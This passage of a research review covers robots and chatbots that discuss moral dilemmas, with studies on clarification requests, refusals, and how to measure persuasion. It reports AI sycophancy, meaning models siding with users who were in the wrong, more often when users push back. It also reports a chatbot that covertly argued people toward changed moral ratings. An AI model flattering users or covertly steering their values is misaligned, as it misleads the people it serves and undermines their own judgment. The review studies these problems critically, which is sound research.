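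Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to constant challenge in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared three versions of GPT-4o: one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned those views and offered counterarguments without announcing that it would. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three about a personal situation, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming version. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

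In a separate three-week trial, people who talked with the challenging version felt less certain of their views than those who talked with the affirming one, which fits the idea that disagreement can lower certainty. However, people with the affirming version were no more certain than those with the neutral one, so the trial gives little reason to think a robot must argue with people to keep them from becoming overconfident.

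### When a question sounds like consent

A robot's question can convey a message that nobody intended, even though asking seems safer than disagreeing. If a person says "punch Sean" and the robot knows two people called Sean, a typical dialogue system asks which one as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. The question makes the robot sound willing to punch one of them, even if it would never do so. Refusing later to punch Sean Bailey doesn't help much, because the robot may still seem willing to punch the other Sean.

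Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether such questions affect people who overhear them. They showed online participants a video of a Pepper robot in a laboratory with two computers, one of which was running a colleague's experiment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Most ratings were low. A second video showed a person asking the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. In both versions, the robot asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the right. Participants then answered the same two questions.

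Jackson and Williams analysed the answers of 58 people, 29 for each version. Those who saw the "knock over" video raised both ratings by about one standard deviation more than the "inspect" group did, which is a large effect. They came to think that the robot was more willing to cause damage and that the damage was more acceptable. The data were more than 300 times as probable if the two videos had different effects as if they had the same effect.

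But the "knock over" group also heard a person calmly ask for the damage, and Jackson and Williams point out that this request, rather than the robot, could have changed the ratings. Merely hearing the idea again might also have changed them.

Their solution is to do the moral reasoning first. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), they describe a program that lists the possible meanings of a request and simulates each one to check whether the robot could carry it out without doing anything forbidden. What the robot says depends on how many meanings pass:

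- If none passes, it explains why it can't do any of them.
- If exactly one passes, it says that it assumes the person meant this one, and does it.
- If several pass, it asks which the person meant, and mentions only those.

For example, when someone says "Get the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile to touch, the robot fetches the plastic one and explains why it left the other.

To test the program, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which an office worker asks Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one, the robot asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal found the robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. They also thought the robot less willing to steal and judged the theft less permissible, though the evidence for this last difference was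 weaker.

This experiment removes the main doubt about the earlier one, because the person makes the same request in both videos. It doesn't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. A third video in which the robot says nothing would help distinguish the two. In both experiments, people watched someone else's conversation and rated what they saw, so neither shows that a robot's question would change what anyone does.

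The same problem could arise with Mr. Smith. If the nurse asks for help with the junkyard story and Immanuel replies, "Should Jonas tell him today or tomorrow?", it has accepted the lie without discussing it. But the program depends on a list of forbidden acts, and people disagree about whether this lie belongs on one. The robot should raise the moral question first, by asking, "Before we plan when to say it, are you sure he should be misled at all?"

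A robot that asks "Why should Jonas lie?" isn't offering to help with the lie, but it might still imply that a reasonable person could defend lying. That is accurate for a story that divides people almost evenly. But if a robot asked in the same tone why someone wanted to hit a patient, it could make hitting patients sound like a matter of opinion. Jackson and Williams did not test this kind of question.

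### How strongly to object

Jackson and Williams planned to compare three kinds of reply to an immoral request. For the lie, they might be:

- a question that draws attention to the norm: "Do you really want Jonas to deceive him?"
- a refusal: "Jonas can't tell a patient something false."
- a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask Jonas to lie to a patient. It's wrong."

Jackson and Williams report from earlier work with a colleague that people like a robot less if the politeness of its refusal doesn't match how serious the violation is. People can also find a robot too harsh even when it is defending a moral norm. A question seems about right for the lie to Mr. Smith, which about half the participants wanted, and a rebuke would be too harsh. A question may be too weak a response to theft.

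A robot should also make clear why it is refusing. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five conditions for accepting an instruction: the robot knows how to do it, is physically able to, has the time, has a role that obliges it to, and would not violate any norm by doing it. "Jonas can't do that" could mean that any one of these conditions is unmet. A nurse who takes it to mean that Jonas doesn't know how to tell a story may offer to write one for him.

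People sometimes give way to a robot that objects. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a small NAO robot to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot had just built the red tower, and it protested when they told it to knock that one down. If they insisted, it protested again and eventually acted distressed, but it obeyed after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower before the other towers switched to another one when the robot protested. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. Later versions with a different-looking robot, and with text instead of speech, had similar effects.

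The experiment shows that protest can work, but a discussion robot shouldn't copy the distress, because acting upset pressures people without giving them a reason. Jonas's lie relies on the same pressure, since it is meant to make Mr. Smith exercise out of pity for a robot on its way to the junkyard.

### Models that take the user's side

A robot that runs on a language model is more likely to have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. Early tests checked whether a model accepted false statements, but personal questions often contain none. *ELEPHANT* (2025) therefore introduced a way to measure social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), one form is moral endorsement, which means agreeing with whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents.

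Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

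Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and thought its answers were better. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain these results. If so, Immanuel may help the nurse most by continuing to bring up Mr. Smith.

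In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) measured moral sycophancy by giving four chatbots 1,000 conflicts, each told once by the person a forum had cleared and once from the other side. A chatbot counted as sycophantic if it told both that they were not at fault. A high rate is a bad sign because the forum had found somebody at fault in these conflicts, though the two answers don't always contradict each other, since a conflict can be nobody's fault. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 82% of cases through its API, which developers use to build a model into their own products, and in 43% through its ordinary chat interface. Across the various measures, however, the chat interfaces were generally more sycophantic. Anyone building a robot should therefore test the finished robot, because results for the same model accessed another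 way may not apply.

The 2017 Immanuel would fail this test in the opposite way, by telling both parties that they were wrong. In both cases, the answer depends on who is asking rather than on what happened.

Recent models may be less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted to know what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate is much lower than the figures from the Reddit posts, but the two aren't comparable because many ordinary questions give a model no opportunity to flatter, while every Reddit post came from somebody the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

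Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't, which is the more worrying result for a robot that disagrees. Some of the difference may be because people push back more in difficult conversations. Anthropic trained its next models on invented conversations of this kind, and the rate for relationship advice fell by half from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, though other changes between the two models may have contributed. A discussion robot needs to be tested for this too. It should change its mind when the nurse gives it a new fact, for example that Mr. Smith asked Jonas to trick him, but not when she repeats herself more loudly. MoralDial's training in revision didn't distinguish between these cases.

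### People who want an oracle

Agreement isn't the only thing people look for. Many want the model to decide for them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, published in September 2026, call this using a model as an oracle, and distinguish it from asking for help with one's own thinking. Applied to Mr. Smith, their four kinds of request would look like this:

| What the person wants to do | Asking an oracle | Asking for help with thinking |
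|---|---|---|
| Understand someone | "Why won't he exercise?" | "What might make a man like him refuse?" |
| Judge an act | "Is it wrong to lie to him?" | "What would people say for and against lying to him?" |
| Choose what to do | "What should Jonas do?" | "What could Jonas try?" |
| Put something into words | "Write what Jonas should tell him." | "Can you make my draft kinder?" |

In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding or judging were oracle questions. Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 141,000 messages donated by 52 people, some dating back to late 2022. For any one person, the odds that a personal question was an oracle question rose by about 40% a year. Oracle questions stayed about level as a share of everything people typed, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing.

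Few of the donors realised this. They ranked asking for considerations on both sides as their second most common use, but it came second to last in their actual messages. After seeing the analysis, 19 of the 52 said they wanted to use AI less as an oracle.

People asked a model that challenged them for the right answer about as often as they asked one that affirmed them. Cheng and colleagues analysed the conversations from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial and found that these oracle requests made up 5.5% of messages to the challenging model, 5.4% of those to the affirming model and 4.4% of those to the balanced one. The differences are small, but they suggest a drawback to a robot that contradicts everybody, because a person who faces constant objections may just ask it for the right answer.

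Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to add a line to the prompt saying that the user wants to work the matter out alone. This made all seven models they tested less likely to give the user an interpretation or decision. When the models had to guess the user's goal, the three commercial ones assumed in about half of cases that the user wanted a fast answer. The researchers also retrained four open models on pairs of answers, marking as better the answer that left more for the user to work out. This worked about as well as the prompt.

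Both remedies have drawbacks. When 198 people compared answers, they chose the retrained model's 46% of the time. When asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's 53% of the time, which is not distinguishable from an even split. Cheng and colleagues measured only what the models said, so they don't know whether users would start asking different questions or just take their old ones to another chatbot.

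### An assistant that questions instead of advising

Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that would question a person, as Socrates did, to help them reason better, instead of taking in their values and returning a recommendation. It could ask what a word means, whether the facts are right, or whether two opinions are consistent, but the person would still reach the conclusion themselves.

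For example, the nurse might say that lying to patients is always wrong. The assistant could ask whether she has ever told a frightened patient that an injection wouldn't hurt. She might decide that this was wrong too, or that it wasn't really a lie, or that "always" was too strong. Any of these answers would make her view clearer without the assistant telling her which to choose.

Questions can steer people as much as advice does. "How would he feel if he found out?" is in effect an argument for honesty. A designer can reduce the problem by pairing it with an opposing question, such as "How would you feel if his heart got worse?", and by keeping a record so that someone can check whether the questions favor one side. Somebody still has to choose the questions, so the assistant can't be completely neutral. But it is easier to say "I've thought about that, and it doesn't change my mind" in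 response to a leading question than to a confident verdict.

An assistant can also use questions to avoid criticizing the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* counts a failure to make direct recommendations as a form of sycophancy, and by that standard a Socratic assistant would seem sycophantic. The judgment should depend on whether the question helps the user see a problem. "Did anyone ask Mr. Smith?" points the nurse to a gap in her plan, whereas "How do you feel about that?" does not challenge it. If the assistant has noticed a serious mistake, it should say so plainly rather than rely on more questions to lead her to it.

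A person can also give consistent answers and still be wrong. If the nurse thinks that patients' wishes never matter, she can apply this view to every case without contradicting herself, and an assistant that looks only for contradictions will have nothing to ask. A consistency check would also miss the problem with the model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which accepted users' framing more often even as its verdicts became steadier. An assistant therefore has to question the user's description of the case as well as the reasoning. Asking "You say nothing else has worked. What has Jonas tried?" may be more useful than any question about duties or consequences.

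Many people don't want only questions. Of the 52 people who donated their messages, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards reaching their own conclusions, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. Some problems also get worse with too much discussion, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a model that will analyse a situation indefinitely can encourage rumination. A reasonable compromise is to ask a few questions first, then give an opinion if the person still wants one.

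### A sample conversation about Jonas

The following conversation puts these ideas together. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

Immanuel first explains its role: "I'd like to hear what you think about something that happened to my colleague Jonas. I'll argue against whichever side you take, so please don't treat my objections as advice." It then tells the story neutrally, including what Jonas has already tried.

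Immanuel asks, "What do you think Jonas should do?" The nurse says that he should tell Mr. Smith the junkyard story, since it's only a white lie. Immanuel doesn't object yet, but asks, "What makes it a white lie?" She replies that it would do him good and nobody would get hurt. A designer can prepare for this answer because participants in Wächter and Lindner's study mentioned the usefulness of the lie nine times, more than any other argument, and called it a white lie six times.

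Before arguing, Immanuel checks that it has understood the user: "So it's all right because it helps him and doesn't hurt anyone. Is that what you mean?" This takes a few seconds and keeps the robot from disputing something she didn't say.

When she confirms this, the robot objects to that reason: "Then here's the other side. He'd be exercising because he was afraid for Jonas, and that might hurt him a little every day." It says "might" because the story doesn't describe how Mr. Smith would feel. The robot raises only one objection for now, because raising three at once would make it easy for her to answer only the weakest.

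The nurse says a bit of worry is better than a heart attack. Immanuel changes one detail and asks, "What if you knew he'd find out next month?" She hesitates and says Jonas probably shouldn't do it then. The robot asks, "Because he'd be hurt, or because he'd stop exercising?" Either answer would be reasonable, and the question helps her find out which she cares about. She says he'd be hurt.

Immanuel ends by returning to the side it has argued against: "I've only given you the case against. His heart is still weak, and Jonas is running out of ideas. How much should the risk of hurting him count against that?" If she asks what it would do, it should say that it is dropping the role before it answers: "I'll stop arguing the other side now. I'd have Jonas talk about the grandchildren first. If that failed, I still wouldn't have him lie, because Mr. Smith hasn't agreed to be misled."

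Some people can't say why they hold a view. Wächter and Lindner's participants gave between zero and six arguments per story. If the nurse says that the lie just feels wrong, Immanuel should wait and then offer a comparison, such as "Would it feel as bad if Jonas told him the exercises were fun?" A list of possible reasons would be easier to answer, but she might pick the one that sounded best. If the comparison doesn't help, Immanuel can say that it's fine not to have a reason ready and move on. It shouldn't treat her silence as an argument for the opposing view.

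If she gets upset, perhaps because doctors once lied to her own father, the robot should stop arguing at once. It could say, "I'm sorry. I was treating this as an exercise, and it isn't one for you. Would you like to stop?" It shouldn't add that she was right all along, because that would be sycophancy under pressure, and she might later wonder whether it had meant any of its objections. If she wants to continue, it can listen to what happened to her father without arguing about Jonas again.

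She might also change her mind and say that Jonas shouldn't lie after all. A robot that followed the 2017 rule strictly would then defend the lie, much as Pepper objected to each of the doctor's choices in Jaishankar's video, and the argument could continue without getting anywhere. Immanuel should ask, "What changed your mind?" If she says that she hadn't thought about how Mr. Smith would feel, it can ask what she would now do about his heart. If she says, "Well, you seemed so sure", it should remind her that it promised to argue against whatever she said, and ask what she thinks of the objection itself.

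## Measuring how moral the robot seems and what the talk does to people

A laboratory that tried out the sample conversation about Jonas with real nurses could measure four different things:

| Target | What the researchers would want to know |
|---|---|
| Perceived morality | Does the nurse think Immanuel is fair, honest and trustworthy? |
| Quality of the reasoning | Are Immanuel's arguments good, whatever she thinks of it? |
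| Change of view | Does she judge the lie differently afterwards? |
| Change in ability | Does she reason better about the next dilemma, when Immanuel isn't there? |

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. The nurse might decide the lie is wrong because Immanuel sounded sure of itself, and be no better at thinking about her next patient. She might also keep her view but find better reasons for it, which a study that measured only changes of view would miss.

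### Trust, reasons and persuasion come apart

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) provides the best evidence for keeping the targets separate. The study used everyday dilemmas in which one option is selfish and the other generous. In one, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online.

In the first study, participants trusted a human adviser more than an AI, but both persuaded them equally. In the second, participants first chatted with an AI that gave either sensible or irrelevant advice, and they trusted the sensible one far more. But when both versions gave the same advice about a new dilemma, the researchers found no significant difference in how far participants' answers moved.

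In the third study, an AI told 663 people to take the selfish option and gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons, just a restatement of the story. One absurd reason was that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. People rated the AI's quality and trustworthiness highest when its reasons were good, but good reasons changed their answers no more than giving no reasons did. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about seven points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about seven points away. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so this result needs to be replicated. They think people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, go along with it.

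Other experiments had similar results. The 1,269 participants in *Justification optional* accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

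So if the nurse changes her mind, researchers can't assume that Immanuel's argument convinced her. Her view might have changed just as much if Immanuel had only said "Jonas shouldn't lie" and retold the story.

### Rating the robot

Blame and wrongness are the most common measures. They can differ because blame is about the agent and wrongness about the act. Stellmach and Lindner cite a study of human behaviour in which people thought violence towards a human was a worse act than violence towards an animal, but thought worse of the person who had hurt the animal.

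People who give a robot a low blame rating may think it did nothing wrong, or that it makes no sense to blame a machine and the manufacturer is responsible. A checkbox for "a robot can't deserve blame" would separate these answers. Blame ratings also don't measure how well the robot reasons. A robot that defends a widely disliked decision very well may get as much blame as one that can't defend it at all.

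For a wider impression of the robot, researchers can use the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), in which people rate how well 18 words describe it. It has no words for moral character, so Stellmach and Lindner added six from research on how people judge each other:

| Scale | Words |
|---|---|
| Warmth | organic, sociable, emotional, compassionate, happy, feeling |
| Competence | reliable, competent, knowledgeable, interactive, responsive, capable |
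| Discomfort | awkward, scary, strange, awful, dangerous, aggressive |
| Morality (added) | just, fair, principled, responsible, honest, trustworthy |

A person's score on each scale is the average of the six ratings. The confident and hesitant versions of Immanuel scored 2.87 and 2.86 out of 5 on morality, and 2.80 and 2.64 on discomfort. Neither difference was significant.

The averages can hide the differences that matter most when the robots argue from different theories. If a utilitarian robot gets 5 for principled, responsible and honest, and 1 for just, fair and trustworthy, it averages 3, the same as a robot that gets 3 for everything. Researchers who compare ethical views should therefore report the ratings for the six morality words separately.

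The robot's verdict can also outweigh everything else when people judge how moral it is. Stellmach and Lindner suspect that many participants decided the robot was immoral just because it would push the man off the bridge. A study of how a robot argues should therefore use a story that divides people, such as the one about Jonas.

Ratings by ordinary participants don't measure the quality of the robot's reasoning. People trained in ethics should assess that by scoring transcripts against written criteria, as experts did for MoReBench. The scorers should not know which robot produced a transcript or how much participants liked that robot.

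### Measuring the person

Questionnaires can measure whether someone leans towards utilitarianism or deontology before and after a conversation. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale asks how far people agree with nine general statements. Some are about harming a few people for the greater good, and others are about helping strangers as much as one's own family. Because these attitudes are separate, a robot could strengthen one and weaken the other without changing the total score. Agreement with general statements also doesn't reliably predict what someone will say about a particular case, such as Mr. Smith's.

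Spoken arguments are closer to the actual thinking. Researchers transcribe the answers, draw up a list of arguments, and have two people independently mark which ones each participant used. Simple agreement between the coders can be misleading. Suppose each coder finds the argument about trust in 10% of answers, and they agree on 90% of answers. Coders who ticked boxes at random at the same rate would already agree on 82%, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

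κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

That is mediocre, and the coders should clarify their definitions before they continue.

Counting the arguments people give favors those who talk more. A nurse who gives five weak reasons would score higher than a nurse who makes only the good point that nobody has asked Mr. Smith what he wants. Some people also have reasons they don't mention, particularly to a robot.

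To find out whether a conversation improved someone's reasoning, researchers need to give that person a new dilemma to work through without the robot. Raters who don't know which group the person was in can then check whether the person considered the side they rejected, noticed missing facts or thought of another option. Asking people whether the talk made them think is easier, but it only measures their opinion of the talk.

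### How many people a study needs

Of the 45 people who saw the confident Immanuel, 33 (73%) judged that it would be wrong to push the man, compared with 27 of the 35 (77%) who saw the hesitant one. It is unclear whether the study could have detected a difference this small.

The first step is to convert the proportions into an effect size, Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √0.771 − 2 arcsin √0.733 = 0.088

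The conversion is useful because the same gap in percentage points is easier to detect near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Next comes the test statistic that one would expect if the difference were real:

z = h × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) = 0.088 × √(45 × 35 / 80) = 0.39

A two-sided test at the usual 5% level needs a z of 1.96. With an expected z of 0.39, the study has about a 6% chance of getting a result above that threshold. This is the study's power, its probability of finding a difference of this size if it exists.

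Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / h)² = 2 × (2.80 / 0.088)² ≈ 2,025

where 0.84 is the value of z that corresponds to 80% power. The study would need more than 4,000 people in total. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Share who judge the act wrong | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 73% and 77% | about 2,000 |
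| 73% and 83% | about 270 |
| 73% and 93% | about 50 |

Researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest difference that matters and plan the study to detect it. Recruiting 4,000 people to look for a difference of four percentage points would make little sense, since one that small hardly matters to a robot designer.

Low power also means that a non-significant result doesn't show there was no effect. Stellmach and Lindner therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a set limit. They chose a limit of 20 percentage points, though they call their reason for choosing it rather weak, and the result was narrowly significant (p = .047). The 90% confidence interval for hesitation's effect on the share of "wrong" judgments runs from a 19.7-point increase to a 12.1-point decrease. Twenty points is one person in five, so the test rules out only a very large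 effect.

### Five-minute chats that changed moral ratings

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured changes of view directly. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and rated how much punishment each deserved. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again.

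In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the person's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, another chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

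| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 (d = 1.58) | 4.67 (d = 2.27) |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 (d = 0.83) | 6.81 (d = 1.05) |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d expresses a change in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large. (The abstract gives the largest value as 2.07 instead of 2.27.) Ratings rose by about 1.3 points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by 0.5 points when it argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the chat and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. The chats had only weak and inconsistent effects on how much punishment people wanted.

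The immediate effect is convincing, but the lasting one is less certain. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. To check for this drift, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the neutral rounds into high and low groups. Neither group had moved significantly just after the chats, so drift doesn't explain the immediate change. But two weeks later, the high ratings from the neutral rounds had also fallen (p = .005).

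Teng and colleagues point out that the persuaded ratings held steady over the same period, but if the neutral ratings were catching up, the gap between the two was shrinking. Their check compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, which would show how much persuasion was left. After two weeks, their overall persuasion index was still higher for the persuasive chats (0.158 against 0.030, p = .043). However, the index counts movement towards the chatbot's goal in the persuasive chats and only upward movement in the neutral ones, where drift from the two ends of the scale cancels out.

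The use of neutral topics is another limitation, because talking about the manager for five minutes with a chatbot that took no side might also have changed people's ratings. Lyu and colleagues' study is better in this respect because its two models argued for opposite theories.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it, so it would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed. The chatbot was also instructed to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective", but the experiment measured only the ratings, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot did this.

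### What people think of AI advice when they can read it

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. The study took 20 dilemmas from the column and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style to use.

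In a pilot study, 187 people, including members of the public, MBA students, academics and clergy, judged advice without knowing its source. Some rated single answers, and others chose between two answers, one of them from GPT-4. The usefulness ratings did not differ significantly. People who chose between the answers picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it in 55.5% of cases, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a clear preference either way.

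The main study had 642 participants in three groups, and each person saw five dilemmas:

| What participants saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% | 53.7% |

People may lose much of their distrust once they see how good the advice is, but the first two rows can't confirm this because the groups answered different questions. The first group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which answer was more useful. You can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that a programming error removed their planned attention checks. The last two rows are much easier to compare, because both groups answered the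 same question about the same texts. The AI did about seven points worse when the sources were named.

All these figures measure perceived usefulness. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If he is right, people may have preferred the advice partly because it was close to what they already believed. A robot whose advice was similarly close to the nurse's beliefs would get good ratings from her without giving her anything new to think about.

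### Videos, hidden operators and first impressions

Many of the robot studies used videos. Someone watching Immanuel on a screen doesn't have to answer it, can't interrupt, and never waits for a reply. A long pause that looks thoughtful in a video may feel like a malfunction in a live conversation, so researchers should check any result about timing or gestures in person.

Live studies with a hidden operator have a different problem, because the operator's equipment affects the conversation. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, had 25 people discuss ethical dilemmas with a Furhat robot for five minutes at a time. The topics included robot judges and a pill that stops ageing but works for only 5% of people. Five operators, all with experience in the performing arts, controlled the robot in three ways:

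| Operator's equipment | Overall rating of the robot (out of 5) | Perceived intelligence (out of 5) | Average wait for the robot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and automatic transcript, with scripted replies | 2.78 | 3.16 | 6.7 seconds |
| The same, plus live sound | 3.29 | 3.61 | 2.7 seconds |
| Virtual-reality headset, with the operator's own voice and expressions | 3.83 | 3.95 | 2.3 seconds |

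The first two rows matter most for a study of moral reasoning. The operators had the same prepared arguments in both conditions, but when they could hear the person, the robot replied faster and people rated it as more intelligent. Miniota and colleagues did not measure perceived morality, but a seven-second silence would probably affect those ratings too. Laboratories should therefore report the delay before each reply and keep it equal between conditions.

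The headset made the robot more popular but also made it seem less autonomous. When asked afterwards, 42% of users suspected that a person had controlled the headset version, and many of them mentioned its voice. Users who suspect this may be rating the operator's morality instead of the robot's.

Most participants in these studies were also new to robots. About 65% of Miniota and colleagues' users had no experience with social robots, and most of Stellmach and Lindner's participants had never had contact with a robot. Their ratings may reflect the novelty of a talking head, which would wear off in a care home within weeks. Researchers could test this by repeating the sessions with the same people.

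Another limitation is that all of Wächter and Lindner's participants were students. They are younger than most nurses and far younger than Mr. Smith, and few of them have had to decide what to tell a patient. The 12-country study is a useful check on narrow samples, but it covered advisers in general, so it can't replace a study of nurses with a robot.

### Can a language model stand in for the participants?

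Simulated participants would solve the sample size problem cheaply. A researcher describes a person to a language model, gives it the story and asks it to fill in the questionnaire as that person would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers often justify this by showing that a model reproduces existing human results before they use it for new questions.

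In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agreement holds when the story changes. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. Four models and 374 people rated the scenarios, with each person seeing either the original or the reworded versions.

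The models' ratings of the original scenarios correlated almost perfectly with people's. Rewording the scenarios lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people from .99 to .53. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while the model's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at .54 for people and .99 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, performed about the same as the model it was based on.

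These models are old, and current ones would probably notice the difference between shaming and shaving, but newer models have subtler faults. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Like people, the models generally thought better of a doctor who reported it. But people did not see that doctor as more eager to help others, while every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. A study that relied on these models would get the verdict roughly right but the reasons for it wrong, which is a serious problem for research on moral arguments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests one possible cause. In all three model families tested, the further training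 that turns a raw model into an assistant made its answers less like people's.

Simulated participants are still useful for improving a questionnaire before people see it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses models' written reasoning to check whether different groups would understand a question as intended. Schröder and colleagues also recommend language models for pilot testing, but not as a source of data.

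### A protocol for testing a discussion robot

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether talking with Immanuel improves nurses' moral reasoning. It could assign them at random to four groups:

| Group | What happens for ten minutes | What a comparison with the first group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Immanuel asks for reasons, objects, and then returns to the other side | |
| Verdict only | Immanuel recommends the option the nurse rejected and retells the story | Whether its questions and arguments add anything to bare advice |
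| Screen | The same discussion as text | Whether the physical robot and its voice matter |
| Thinking alone | The nurse writes down her reasons | Whether the discussion is better than time to think |

1. **Choose one main outcome and publish the plan.** For this question, it should be the quality of reasoning about a new dilemma. If the smallest important difference is 0.4 standard deviations, the study needs 2 × (2.80 / 0.4)² = 98 people per group. Teng and colleagues lost 11% of their participants before the follow-up, so the laboratory should recruit about 110 per group, or 440 in all. At ten sessions a day, that takes about nine working weeks. A laboratory that can't manage this should drop two of the groups instead of running four small ones.
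2. **Measure first.** Before the conversation, each nurse rates several dilemmas, says how certain she is, and explains her answer to one of them.
3. **Hold the conversation live.** The researchers record every delay, interruption and misunderstanding. If there is a hidden operator, the same people should operate the robot in all the groups that use it.
4. **Test reasoning before asking for opinions.** The nurse discusses a new dilemma without the robot, then rates the original one again. She rates Immanuel's warmth, competence and morality last, so that thinking about the robot doesn't influence her other answers.
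5. **Score the reasoning blind.** Two raters score the nurses' answers, and ethicists separately score Immanuel's arguments. Neither group knows the nurses' ratings of the robot.
6. **Ask what participants suspected.** "Did you think a person was controlling the robot?" and "Did you feel that it was trying to change your mind?" are better than inferring the answers from how much people liked it.
7. **Repeat the measurements after two weeks,** with another new dilemma and for all the groups, so that ordinary drift shows up in the comparison.
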